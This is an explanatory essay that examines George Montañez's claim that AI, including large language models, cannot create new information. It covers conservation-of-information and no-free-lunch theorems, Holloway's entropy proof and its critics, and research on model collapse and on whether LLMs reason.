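# George Montañez's argument that AI cannot create new information

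## What does Montañez claim, and what does he mean by information?

George D. Montañez is a computer scientist at Harvey Mudd College who argues that large language models do not generate information of their own. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that learns from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. In Montañez's view, learning systems succeed because people supply them with information, partly in the data and partly in the assumptions that designers build in. He supports this view with theorems about search and learning, and has presented it to general audiences in lectures, interviews and articles. Some of his colleagues have drawn stronger conclusions than he does from similar mathematics.

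Much of his research concerns what machine learning cannot do. He wrote his doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University on why machine learning works, according to his biography from COSM, a technology conference. He then worked as a data scientist at Microsoft. He directs Harvey Mudd's AMISTAD Lab, whose members treat machine learning as a search for small targets and describe themselves as "often proving impossibility results for learning".

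His biography also lists statistical design detection, the attempt to tell from an object alone whether an intelligent agent caused it. On the Mind Matters podcast *Bingecast* (2020), he compared this with the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell from typed answers whether a person or a machine wrote them. He said both methods rest on the assumption that intelligent agents can do things that unintelligent processes cannot, and that the difference shows in the results. On this view, anyone who accepts the Turing test as scientific cannot dismiss in advance the design detection of intelligent design theorists, who hold that some features of nature show evidence of an intelligent cause. The question of whether a machine can originate information seems to rest on a similar assumption.

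Montañez has also published articles on AI for general readers on Mind Matters, the website behind that podcast. According to its *About* page, the site is published by the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, part of the Discovery Institute in Seattle. The Center's stated mission is to study AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", and in *What's at Stake in the Debate over AI* (2018) it sided with humans "forever remaining exceptional in the face of machines". The publisher had therefore taken a position before any theorem was involved. Montañez's author page lists only two articles and a video excerpt from a talk. The rest of the site's coverage of him is mostly interviews and short reports in which other people summarise what he said on panels. Those summaries are weaker evidence of his view than the articles he signed.

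### The claim in its current form

Montañez made the claim most recently in the abstract of a lecture, *Large Language Models, Model Collapse, and the Conservation of Information*, which he gave at Baylor University on 14 November 2025. He was due to give it again, with the same abstract, at the University of Cambridge on 17 February 2026. In the abstract, he asks whether language models think and reason, and whether they are "perpetual information machines" that turn finite training data into endless coherent and correct text. He answers that theory and experiment both count against the thesis that these models are "rational, information-generating entities".

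With that phrase, Montañez denies both that the models are rational and that they generate information. For him, whether they are rational depends on whether they reach conclusions on logical grounds or by statistical association. The second denial depends on what information is, and the abstract doesn't define it.

Montañez also does not claim that AI will stop improving. In his February 2026 Mind Matters article *Of Logic and Lawyers*, he wrote that he is "reluctant to place hard restrictions on what AI systems will eventually do", because engineers have not yet exhausted what they can get from the patterns in web-scale text. He said this was not a change of mind and cited a talk he gave in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. He does not name the talk, but it may be either of two from that year, both of which left the question open. At a gala of the Bradley Center, probably its launch in July,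 he asked whether people could approximate themselves so closely that the difference would no longer matter. At a business ethics forum at Baylor in October, he said it remained to be seen whether approximations to minds could become good enough to behave like free and conscious beings.

Mind Matters published the October talk as *AI: Think About Ethics Before Trouble Arises* (2019), and it is the best evidence of which harms worry him. He called fears of a machine takeover not entirely irrational but "a bit premature". He was concerned about the damage that existing systems do, and named weapons, fraud, inequality, invasions of privacy and negligence. His example was software that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend. Such software may count early run-ins with the police against a person, and because police patrol poor minority neighbourhoods more heavily, it then punishes people for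 where they live. He connected this to the technical point that a learning program with no assumptions beyond its training data can memorise but cannot generalise, so its answer to each new case is equivalent to a coin flip. He argued that since every working system needs biases, developers lose nothing by choosing ones that are just. *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (2019), by Montañez, Hayase and colleagues, presents the technical point formally.

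William Dembski, a colleague and leading theorist of intelligent design, made a much stronger claim at the Center's launch. In remarks later published as *How Humans Can Thrive in a World of Increasing Automation*, he argued that mathematical results on search show that no universal problem solver can exist. He saw "zero evidence" that machines would ever match human intelligence, and credited humans with the general ability that algorithms lack. Montañez's published position is compatible with machines that perform very well, but he disputes where the performance comes from. His claim is therefore hard to refute with an impressive result, and it yields few predictions about which results to expect.

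### Three meanings of "new information"

People who argue over whether AI creates information often have different quantities in mind.

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in the 1940s, measured information by uncertainty. An outcome with probability P carries log₂(1/P) bits, and the average over all possible outcomes is the entropy, written H. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The measure doesn't depend on meaning or truth, and a page of random letters has more entropy than a page of English because its letters are harder to predict.

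Active information is a different quantity, which measures how much a search improves on blind chance. If a coin is lost under one of 1,024 squares in a field, someone digging at random finds it on the first try with probability 1/1,024. A metal detector that narrows the location to four squares raises that probability to 1/4. This is a 256-fold improvement, or 8 bits of active information, since 2⁸ = 256. That gain leads to the question of who supplied the detector.

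New information can also mean new knowledge in the everyday sense, something true that nobody knew before. For example, no one has calculated the digits of π beyond a certain point. The definition of π already determines those digits, so they would not surprise a reasoner with unlimited computing power, but the first person to calculate one of them still learns something that nobody knew.

In his lecture, Montañez must mean information in the search sense. Conservation of information, in his title, is the idea that finding a method with a given advantage takes at least as much information as the method then provides. Shannon's measure would not fit the abstract, because a generator of random letters would then trivially count as a perpetual information machine. He doubts that a machine can endlessly supply *correct* text, and correct sentences are a small target among all the strings of letters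 it could print.

The popular version of the claim, that AI cannot discover anything new, relies on the everyday meaning of "information" and does not follow from the search version. The digger found a coin whose location nobody knew, even though the detector supplied all 8 bits of advantage.

### Holloway's proof from entropy

The most direct statement that AI cannot create information comes from Eric Holloway, not Montañez. Holloway is an electrical engineer and a senior fellow of the Bradley Center. His 2023 article *Can AI Create its Own Information?*, also on Mind Matters, offers a short proof that uses Shannon's entropy. The theorems of Montañez's lab concern how well a search hits its target, so either argument could be right even if the other is wrong.

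Holloway starts from the sound theorem that applying a function F to a random quantity X never raises its entropy, or H(F(X)) ≤ H(X). A function gives each input exactly one output, so it can merge different inputs but cannot split one. For example, a roll of a fair die has six equally likely results and an entropy of log₂ 6, about 2.58 bits. Recording only whether the result is odd or even lowers the entropy to 1 bit, while doubling the result leaves it at 2.58 bits. The general proof writes the entropy of the pair, H(X, F(X)), in two ways. It equals H(X), because anyone who knows X also knows F(X). It also equals H(F(X)) + H(X | F(X)), where the last term is the uncertainty about X that remains once F(X) is known. That term cannot be negative, so H(F(X)) cannot exceed H(X).

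He then calls the training data D, the training procedure T and the step that generates new text G. Training yields a model T(D), and the model's output is G(T(D)). Applying the theorem twice gives

H(G(T(D))) ≤ H(T(D)) ≤ H(D).

Holloway concludes from this that AI never holds more information than its human-made data, whatever the algorithm, and that the singularity, when machines take over from human creativity, will never happen.

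The problem starts with G, because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the program around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The output then depends on both the model and a random input R, so the limit becomes H(D) + H(R), which can be as large as one likes. Suppose D is a record of 100 fair coin tosses, which contains 100 bits. A program that learns from it only that heads and tails come up about equally often can then print 10,000 new tosses, which contain close to 10,000 bits. So Holloway's statement that the cycle of training and generating can only lose information is false for a system that samples.

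This refutation is superficial, because nobody learns anything from the extra tosses. Glauco Amigo, an engineer who defends a conclusion close to Holloway's, anticipates it in *Natural Intelligence Creates Information; AI Processes It*, also on Mind Matters. He writes that any novelty randomness adds comes from the random input. That is fair, but in saying so he concedes that entropy was the wrong measure.

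Entropy can fall as usefulness rises. Suppose a program removes every faulty proof from a large pile of attempts, most of them wrong. Because the program is a function, it cannot raise the pile's entropy and will normally lower it, yet a mathematician would much rather have the proofs that remain. The limit is also very loose. The text used to train a large model runs to trillions of words, while the proof of an important theorem may fill a few pages. The inequality allows those pages to contain a result that appears nowhere in the data, just as a program given two numbers can print their product even when it is neither of those numbers.

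### What a limited reasoner can learn from a computation

A defender of Holloway could argue that the inequality still nearly holds, because computers seldom use true randomness. They usually stretch a short random seed into a long sequence with a pseudorandom generator, a fixed procedure whose output looks random. With a 128-bit seed, the entropy of the model's total output exceeds that of the data by at most 128 bits.

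Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make the same observation about pseudorandom sampling but draw a different conclusion. They trace the general principle that computation cannot create information to the classical theory's assumption that whoever receives the data has unlimited computing power. Their alternative sets a time limit. Among all programs that can predict the data within that limit, it selects the one that minimises the program's length plus the number of bits needed to encode the data using its predictions. That program's length is the data's *epiplexity*, which measures the structure that a reasoner with that much time can extract. The number of bits needed for the encoding is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what still looks random.

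On these definitions, a deterministic computation can create information. Finzi and colleagues prove that when a secure pseudorandom generator stretches a seed of k random bits to n bits, the time-bounded entropy rises by more than n − k − nε − c, where ε is negligibly small and c is a constant. When the seed is short and the output is long, the increase is nearly n bits. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. All the new information is random-looking, and the epiplexity hardly grows. The theorem therefore overturns the principle for any realistic observer, but it does not show that computation can create information worth knowing.

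To study structure, Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off and that change step by step according to the state of a cell and its two neighbours. They ran three such rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The last row adds nothing for a reasoner with unlimited time, because the first row and the rule determine it. The models learned rule 15's simple pattern almost at once and had little more to find. They made no progress under rule 30, so its output was pure noise to them. Under rule 54 they kept improving as they received more computing power, which means, as measured by epiplexity, that the computation had produced a good deal of learnable structure. These measurements are estimates from training runs, and Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity does not indicate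 whether the structure is relevant to any particular task. Still, the experiment fits ordinary experience of mathematics, where people learn a great deal by working out what their axioms already imply.

A narrower form of Holloway's argument still holds. Under the data processing inequality, processing a dataset cannot increase the information it contains about its source. If a photograph is too blurred to distinguish a 3 from an 8 on a number plate, no software can recover the digit from that photograph alone. A machine needs new observations to learn facts about the world that its data don't settle. It doesn't need them to calculate the digits of π, prove theorems or find the best moves in a game with fixed rules, because the definitions, axioms or rules already determine the answers, which only have to be computed.

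Neither inequality distinguishes machines from people. F can be any function, so if a brain is a physical system that turns its inputs, plus some noise, into speech, the same limit applies to people. Amigo sees this and adds a premise about free will. He works with algorithmic information, the length of the shortest program that prints a given text, which also cannot grow by more than a constant when a fixed program processes the text. He grants that on a strict materialist view, human choices cannot add to it either. He says humans create information because they have free will and their decisions do not follow from prior physical states. The contrast between human and machine then rests on that premise, which the inequality does not support.

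## What do his theorems on search and bias prove?

Montañez's theorems about search build on the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready developed in the 1990s. Those earlier theorems show that all search or learning algorithms, including random guessing, perform equally well on average across all possible problems of a certain kind.

The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström (2005), in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems*, explains the result with a deck of cards. Someone spreads a well-shuffled deck face down and tries to find the ace of spades by turning over as few cards as possible. No order of turning is better than any other, because the cards already turned give no hint of where the ace is. Averaging over all possible problems has the same effect as shuffling. Suppose a problem gives each possible answer a score. If every way of assigning scores counts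 equally, the scores seen so far reveal nothing about the others, so a clever rule for choosing the next answer does no better on average than picking an untried one at random.

The No Free Lunch theorems have some consequences that look absurd. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) imagines two scientists who choose among the same learning algorithms by testing them on data held back from training. One picks the algorithm with the best score and the other picks the one with the worst, yet they do equally well on average across all problems. Wolpert does not recommend picking the worst, but he concludes that scientists who prefer the best are relying on an assumption about which problems the world contains, and that nobody has yet stated this assumption formally.

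### Learning as a search

*The Famine of Forte*, which Montañez released as a preprint in 2016 and published in 2017, treats learning as a kind of search. A search problem has three parts. The search space Ω contains all the possible answers, the target T is the set of good answers, which is hidden from the algorithm, and the information resource F is whatever guides the search, such as training data or a scoring function. The algorithm gives each answer a probability based on the information it has received from F so far, picks an answer at random according to those probabilities, receives information about it from F, and repeats. Its score, q, is the probability that a guess lands in T, averaged over all the guesses it makes. The baseline, p, is the same probability for a uniformly random guess, so p = k/|Ω|, where k is the number of answers in T and |Ω| is the number in Ω.

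One of his examples is binary classification, in which a program sorts items into two classes. Suppose it has to mark 100 emails as spam or not spam. Ω is the set of all 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings, the target is the set of labellings with at most 10 mistakes, and the resource is a set of training examples. The program uses the examples to choose one labelling, which counts as a single guess. The target contains about 1.9 × 10¹³ labellings, or roughly 2⁴⁴, so a blind guess succeeds with a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁶, and the difficulty of the problem is about 56 bits. The paper gives 59 bits, which is the figure for at most nine mistakes.

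### Why favourable problems are rare

Montañez's first theorem takes every target with k members and pairs each one with every resource in some collection of bit strings. He proves that the share of these pairs on which a given algorithm succeeds with probability q_min or more is at most

p / q_min.

For the emails, with q_min set at one half, the limit is about 2⁻⁵⁵, or three in 10¹⁷.

The proof starts with a single fixed resource. The algorithm's probabilities for the answers depend only on that resource, so they are the same whichever target is the real one. They add up to 1, and each answer belongs to a fraction k/|Ω| of the targets, so the chance of success averaged over all targets is exactly p. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative and averages p can reach q_min in at most a fraction p/q_min of cases. For example, when each target is a single answer, no more than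 two answers can each have a probability of one half. The same limit holds for every resource, and so for all pairs of target and resource together.

Each target appears paired with accurate, irrelevant and misleading resources, and all of these count equally. For example, a set of training emails with every label reversed has the same weight as a correctly labeled set.

A corollary restates the limit in bits. The active information of a search is log₂(q/p), so an advantage of b bits means that q is 2ᵇ times p. By the theorem, an algorithm can have an advantage of b bits or more on at most a fraction 2⁻ᵇ of problems. An advantage of 8 bits, like the metal detector's in the coin example, is possible on at most one problem in 256. Montañez calls this conservation of information, because finding such a problem takes at least b bits. Strictly, the corollary only limits how many such problems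 there are. Finding one takes at least b bits only if the searcher picks problems blindly, a condition Montañez himself states when he specifies that the searcher has no knowledge of the domain.

His third main result drops the even pairing and lets the resource depend on the target, as useful training data do. The average chance of success then obeys

q ≤ [I(T;F) + D(P_T‖U_T) + 1] / I_Ω.

Here I_Ω = log₂(|Ω|/k) is the difficulty of the problem in bits. I(T;F) is the mutual information, the number of bits the resource reveals about the target. D(P_T‖U_T) measures how predictable the target is before anyone consults the resource, and it is zero when all targets of size k are equally likely. The 1 allows for luck. A correct answer narrows down the target by I_Ω bits, because it rules out every target that does not contain it. But the algorithm derives its answer from F, so on average the answer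 cannot reveal more about the target than F does. If all targets are equally likely in the email example, the training data must supply roughly 27 bits of information about the target for the program to succeed half the time.

Montañez calls this a "more optimistic picture", and it does leave plenty of room for success. If the target never changes, D alone is at least as large as I_Ω, and the bound permits certain success with no resource, which an algorithm with the right answer built in would achieve. The bound also does not account for computing time, so a resource that fully determines the target counts as revealing all of it, however long the answer takes to work out.

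One weakness of the framework is that q averages over all guesses, so a search gets a low score if it fails 999 times and then succeeds. *Decomposable Probability-of-Success Metrics in Algorithmic Search* (Sam, Williams and colleagues, 2020), a later paper from Montañez's lab, extends the theorems to other measures, including success on the final guess alone.

### Bias that adds up to zero

The 2019 paper on bias-free learning, which the Walter Bradley Center partly funded, turns the question round. Montañez and colleagues fix one target t and let the resource vary, drawing it from a distribution 𝒟 that describes which datasets are likely to turn up. They define bias as the average chance of success minus the chance of a blind guess:

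Bias(𝒟, t) = E[q(t, F)] − k/|Ω|.

Suppose a prize is in one of four boxes, and a searcher opens one, choosing among them with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. A blind guess succeeds with probability 0.25, so the searcher has a bias of +0.45 towards the first box and −0.15 towards each of the other three. These biases add up to zero. They also add up to zero if the target is a pair of boxes, where a blind guess succeeds half the time. The bias is then +0.3 for each of the three pairs that include the first box and −0.3 for each of the three that don't. Montañez and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm and any distribution of resources, the biases towards all targets of a given size add up to zero. As with the first theorem, this is because probabilities add up to 1, so a higher chance of finding one answer means a lower chance of finding others.

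They also prove that an algorithm with zero bias towards a target does no better than chance on it. This follows from the definition of bias, since average success is p plus the bias. Another theorem, also using Markov's inequality, shows that the probability of drawing a resource that gives success of at least q_min is at most (p + Bias)/q_min. In their example there are 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, 2¹⁰ of them are good, and the desired success rate is one half. With zero bias the limit is (2¹⁰/2¹⁰⁰)/(1/2) = 2⁻⁸⁹, less than two in 10²⁷. The 2¹⁰ is an illustrative assumption, and the count of roughly 2⁴⁴ from the email example would give about 2⁻⁵⁵. With a bias of 0.25, the limit rises to about one half.

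This technical bias is broader than the usual meaning in machine learning, which is the assumptions a designer builds in. For example, a searcher might always open the box named on a slip of paper. If the slips are always right, the bias towards the correct box is +0.75. If they name boxes at random, it is zero. The searcher behaves the same way in both cases, so all the bias comes from the slips. "Zero bias" therefore means that the data and the design together give no advantage on average, and such a learner unsurprisingly performs at chance. The theorem does not by itself show that designers must add assumptions to the data. To support that claim, Montañez and colleagues can draw on the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, whom they cite and who had argued much earlier that a program cannot generalise without such assumptions.

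### Active information and intelligent design

Montañez adopted active information, a measure from William Dembski and Robert Marks, an engineer at Baylor University. He had earlier written a paper on search with both of them. *Conservation of Information in Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2009) illustrates the measure with a five-wheel combination lock, for which the hint that all the digits are even provides 5 bits.

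They open with the physicist Léon Brillouin's remark from the 1950s that a computing machine "does not create any new information", which is close to what Montañez now argues about language models. They add that the information in a successful search "results from the action of the programmer". Their own measure doesn't require the information to come from the programmer. They calculate that making Q guesses instead of one adds about log₂ Q bits of active information when success remains unlikely, so 1,024 guesses add about 10 bits. Those bits come from computing time. Something must still recognise the right answer, but nobody has to know in advance where it is.

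In *The Search for a Search*, Dembski and Marks (2010) apply the argument to the search for a good search method. If such a method needs information, someone has to find the method, and Dembski and Marks prove that, under their assumptions, finding it is at least as hard as the original search. In a conversation summarised in Mind Matters' *Information, Evolution & AI*, Dembski explains the idea with an Easter egg hunt. Calls of "warmer" and "colder" help the child find the egg, but the caller must have learned where it is. He uses the principle in that conversation to argue against Darwinian evolution.

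The link to intelligent design was public from the start. Dembski (2009) announced the first paper under the title *New Peer-Reviewed Pro-ID Article in Mainstream Math/Eng Literature*. The paper does not mention intelligent design directly, as *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (2009) observed on The Panda's Thumb, a blog that defends evolutionary theory.

Häggström's critique predates both papers and responds to Dembski's 2002 book *No Free Lunch*, but it applies to the same step in the reasoning. A fitness landscape assigns each DNA sequence a value for how well the organism it produces survives and reproduces. As Häggström reconstructs the argument, either the landscape is a random draw from all possible ones, in which case evolution does no better than blind search and must fail, or a designer must have arranged it. Häggström replies that in a random landscape,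 changing one letter of a healthy genome would be as bad as assembling a new genome by chance, and at the human mutation rate we would all be dead. But real landscapes are clustered, meaning that similar sequences usually give similar results. He sees no need for a designer to explain this, since similar causes tend to have similar effects throughout nature, and there was never a reason to expect natural laws to produce a uniform distribution.

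Later critics responded to active information in the same way. *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015), published on The Panda's Thumb, replies to Winston Ewert, a co-author of Dembski and Marks. It accepts the theorems and disputes only the conclusions drawn from them.

In *The Famine of Forte*, Montañez writes that "seemingly serendipitous agreement" between a problem and a search method needs an explanation, and is evidence that independent processes did not match them blindly. The paper does not argue for design. His remark seems fair, but a shared regularity in nature and a designer would each explain the agreement, and the theorem provides no way to distinguish between them.

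### Do the theorems apply to the real world?

Many researchers object that the problems people face are nothing like a random draw from all possible problems. Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that a no-free-lunch result holds for a set of equally likely problems exactly when the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the scores among the answers always produces another problem in the set. They show that practical classes of problems are unlikely to meet this condition.

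Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, give the objection a measurable form. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data, which Amigo calls algorithmic information, is the length of the shortest program that prints them. Almost all possible data are close to incompressible. No more than one bit string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. Real datasets compress well, and Goldblum and colleagues argue that neural networks favour the same kind of simplicity. They turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images with no meaningful spatial pattern, and networks designed for vision still learned to classify them well. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave number sequences exponentially lower probabilities as their complexity rose. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random settings tended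 to produce simple sequences. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that in discussions of how to build models "the no free lunch theorems should play no part".

Montañez replies to such objections that the classic theorems concern average performance, which depends on how likely each problem is, while his own theorems concern the proportion of problems that suit an algorithm. In the 2016 paper he writes that this proportion is small whatever the real-world distribution of problems. Montañez and colleagues give a similar answer to McDermott's *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019), and add that their results also cover sets that are not closed under permutation.

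The reply is correct about what the theorems assume, but it doesn't show how often algorithms will succeed. Meaningful sentences are a tiny fraction of all strings of letters, yet they fill nearly every page in a library. Similarly, the few problems that suit an algorithm could be almost all the problems it is given. Montañez accepts this possibility when he writes that an algorithm gains on average only if the true distribution is weighted towards problems that favour it.

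The claim about permutation also needs a qualification. The 2016 theorem allows any collection of resources, but its proof averages over every target of a given size, and that set of targets is closed under permutation. Suppose the prize is always in the first of the four boxes. The searcher who opens that box with probability 0.7 then succeeds with that probability on every problem in the set, although p/q_min would limit such success to 0.25/0.7, or 36%, of the problems. The 2019 theorem avoids this difficulty by fixing the target, but its limit includes the bias, which is large exactly when the resources suit the target.

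Wolpert's position lies between the two sides. He has never claimed that real problems are uniformly distributed, and he treats the uniform average as a tool for comparing algorithms. But he also insists that knowing the real distribution is non-uniform isn't enough to choose an algorithm, because performance depends on how well the algorithm is aligned with the problems it meets. Goldblum and colleagues offer evidence of such an alignment between the tendency of networks to favour simple patterns and the frequency of those patterns in the world. Montañez and colleagues would call that tendency a bias, and they name Occam's razor, the rule of favouring simpler explanations, as an example of one. The remaining dispute is over how many kinds of problem a single bias can help solve. If a general preference for simplicity works for vision, language and airline delays, then designers need not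 supply a separate insight for each problem, and the theorems put no limit on how many real problems that preference can serve.

The theorems also do not require the information to come from a human. Montañez defines a resource as any finite string of bits that the algorithm can consult. It may be a dataset that people labelled, a series of instrument readings, the output of another program or the rules of a proof checker. The mathematics concerns only how strongly the resource depends on the target. His opening example is a security team trying to work out which landmark a criminal gang will attack. The team's resource is its surveillance data, which are useful because the gang's movements affect what the watchers record. Nobody on the team knew the target beforehand, and an automatic camera could have collected the same data.

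## How does he apply the argument to large language models?

Montañez published his main theorems before ChatGPT existed and did not mention large language models in them. When he discusses these models in public, he also argues that they cannot sustain themselves on their own output and that they do not reason.

He made the point about output at the COSM technology conference in 2023. He said that if you trained ChatGPT only on its own outputs, "it would very quickly devolve", and he took this to mean that such systems do something different from what people do. Mind Matters' *COSM 2023 Now on YouTube!* presents the remark as support for the view that AI may never surpass the human mind. In the passage it quotes, he is more cautious and ends by asking whether AI will ever reach rationality or consciousness.

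### Model collapse

According to a summary of the panel in Mind Matters' *The Limits and Possibilities of Artificial Intelligence*, he was talking about model collapse. Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy that occurs when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models.

Suppose a word makes up 1% of a language, and a model generates a sample of 100 words. Each draw has a 99% chance of giving some other word, so the probability that the rare word is missing from the sample is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it is missing and the next model learns its word frequencies from that sample alone, that model gives the word a probability of zero, and the word can never return. Other words drop out the same way over later generations until only one is left. At the start, the rare word has a 1% chance of being the last one left.

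The best-known study of the effect is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues. They further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They then split that text into blocks of 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They trained each new generation on the previous generation's output. They tracked perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text. When later generations trained on none of the original text, the reported loss was "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

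Shumailov and colleagues say the main cause is sampling error, as in the example of the rare word. Limits of the network and the training procedure also contribute. They generated text with beam search, which probably made the problem worse because it looks for highly probable continuations and so tends to pass over rare ones.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when developers keep the old data. They trained small language models on a collection of simple children's stories and had each model write a new collection of the same size. When they replaced the old stories with the new ones, each generation of models predicted stories like the originals less well. When they added the new stories to the old ones, the error stayed the same or fell. Replacing the old stories with ever larger synthetic collections only slowed the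 decline, so quantity alone does not explain the benefit of keeping the old stories.

They also prove a version of this result for a simple linear model. With replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. With accumulation, the i-th generation adds only 1/i² as much error as the first, so the total stays below 1.65 times the first generation's error. In a similar experiment with pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly even with accumulation, and the models stopped generating details such as glasses.

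The original stories in this experiment came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a fixed dataset of good quality kept the later models stable even though no person had written it.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions of model collapse, some of them conflicting, in 28 papers. They point out that in the OPT-125m experiment, perplexity eventually levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. They argue that the most alarming predictions assume developers delete all earlier data after training each model, which nobody does. Even on that assumption, total collapse may be very slow. In the word-sampling example, the expected number of generations before only one word remains grows in proportion to the sample size. They calculate that, at the scale of all public text, people could train trillions of models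 before noticing the onset of collapse. They expect models to lose some rare material, but don't know how much or how fast.

More recent work examines which outside influences prevent collapse. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can even improve by training on its own output if a verifier, either a person or a better model, first rejects the bad items. In the long run, though, the model also takes on the verifier's errors. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. But *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that in networks of models that learn from one another, a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, as long as that other model draws only on stable sources.

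Hector Zenil, a researcher at King's College London, made a much broader claim in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (2026). In the original version, he says self-training must end in collapse if the share of outside information in the training mix shrinks towards zero, and concludes that the singularity is not near. The technology site Hackaday reported the result under the headline *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning*, and added that models need a constant supply of human-generated data.

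Zenil has since corrected the claim in a revised version of the paper, which shows that the outcome depends on the total outside influence over all generations. Suppose outside data make up 1/2 of the mix in the first round of retraining, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. The share tends to zero, yet after 99 rounds only 1/100 of the model's original error remains, and it keeps shrinking toward zero. If the shares shrink faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half of the original error remains permanently. These figures leave out sampling error, which stays small only if the samples are large enough. Besides human text, Zenil lists sensor readings, failed experiments and proof checkers as possible sources of outside information.

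### Does collapse test conservation of information?

The title of Montañez's lecture mentions both model collapse and conservation of information, but the abstract does not explain how they are connected. The data processing inequality implies that a closed chain of models cannot gain information about the text it started from. Collapse is consistent with that limit, but so is perfect copying, which loses no information.

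Zenil works out both cases. A model that learns perfectly from an unlimited supply of its predecessor's output becomes an exact copy. If it sees only N items, variety (the chance that two randomly drawn items differ) falls on average by a fraction 1/N of its value in each generation. With 100 items, half the variety is gone after about 69 generations. With a trillion, the loss per generation is negligible. The same conservation principle applies in each case and predicts none of these differences, so collapse mainly reflects accumulated sampling error.

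An experiment can only test conservation of information if its result could contradict the principle. One such result would be models in a closed loop becoming steadily more accurate about facts that nothing in their data or design determined. The collapse experiments did not find this. In the experiment with children's stories, the error sometimes fell as synthetic stories accumulated, but those models kept the original stories and also trained for more steps, so they may have learned more from what they already had. The experiments are also only distantly related to Montañez's own theorems, which concern how hard it is to find a favourable problem or method, because the experiments don't involve searching for either.

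The contrast with people in Montañez's COSM remark doesn't follow from model collapse. Scribes who copied manuscripts from earlier copies also accumulated mistakes, but those mistakes aren't evidence about whether scribes could think. A person shut in a room can imitate old notes, but can also check a calculation and cross out the error. A fair comparison would let the model check and correct its work too.

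Model collapse supports part of his case, since a model that learns only by imitating its own samples is not a perpetual information machine. But collapse happens only when a model is retrained. A finished model does not change as it generates text, so it can keep answering questions without getting worse.

Montañez's 2019 theorem does not set a mathematical limit that keeps models from discovering new knowledge, because more informative data can raise a learner's bias, as he defines it. *The Mirage of Machine Minds*, a blog account that dates the Baylor lecture a year too early, presents his theorems as such a limit.

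### The argument that models do not reason

Montañez makes his case about reasoning in *Of Logic and Lawyers*, his February 2026 article for Mind Matters. The economist Gary Smith had argued that AI would not replace lawyers any time soon. A reader asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to analyse Smith's article, and Smith called the result "impressive". Montañez agrees that models summarise and criticise arguments well, but he denies that this shows understanding. He says the training data probably includes Smith's books and articles, as well as many posts in which people accuse each other of overreaching. He adds that when Dembski asked ChatGPT for arguments for intelligent design, it returned many of Dembski's own.

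In outline, Montañez argues that a model produces its right and wrong answers by the same mechanism, and that the wrong ones show this mechanism to be statistical correlation between pieces of text. He takes knowledge to be justified true belief, and holds that justifying a belief requires inferring it from logical grounds. He concludes that a model that reaches a correct answer by correlation has neither reasoned nor shown that it understands. He compares such models to students who memorise formulas, do well on familiar questions and fail when the wording changes.

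The idea about logical grounds comes from the writer C. S. Lewis, who distinguished grounds from causes in his book *Miracles*. "There is smoke because something is burning" gives the cause of the smoke, while "Something must be burning, because there is smoke" gives a ground for concluding that there is a fire. Montañez calls the difference between causes and grounds "vast and unbridgeable".

He illustrates the mechanism with a conversation in which a user told ChatGPT that they needed to wash their car and that the car wash was 100 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. ChatGPT recommended walking. When the user asked how to wash the car after walking there, it suggested bringing a small bag and described the user walking back "with a sparkling car". It recommended driving only after the user pointed out that the car would still be at home. Montañez explains that people who ask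 whether to walk or drive usually care about distance, so the model followed the usual pattern.

He also cites GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 study in which Mirzadeh and colleagues altered school maths problems. By his account, the accuracy of leading models fell by up to 65% when the problems included irrelevant information. In an example from *The Mirage of Machine Minds*, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The total is 190, but several models subtracted five when told that five of the kiwis were a bit smaller than average. *The Fluency Illusion* (2026), another blog post about Montañez's work, wrongly attributes the 65% drop to changes in names and numbers.

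Montañez concedes that engineers may already have eliminated or reduced this failure in many leading models. He argues that the engineers' need to work around it still shows that the models depend on correlation.

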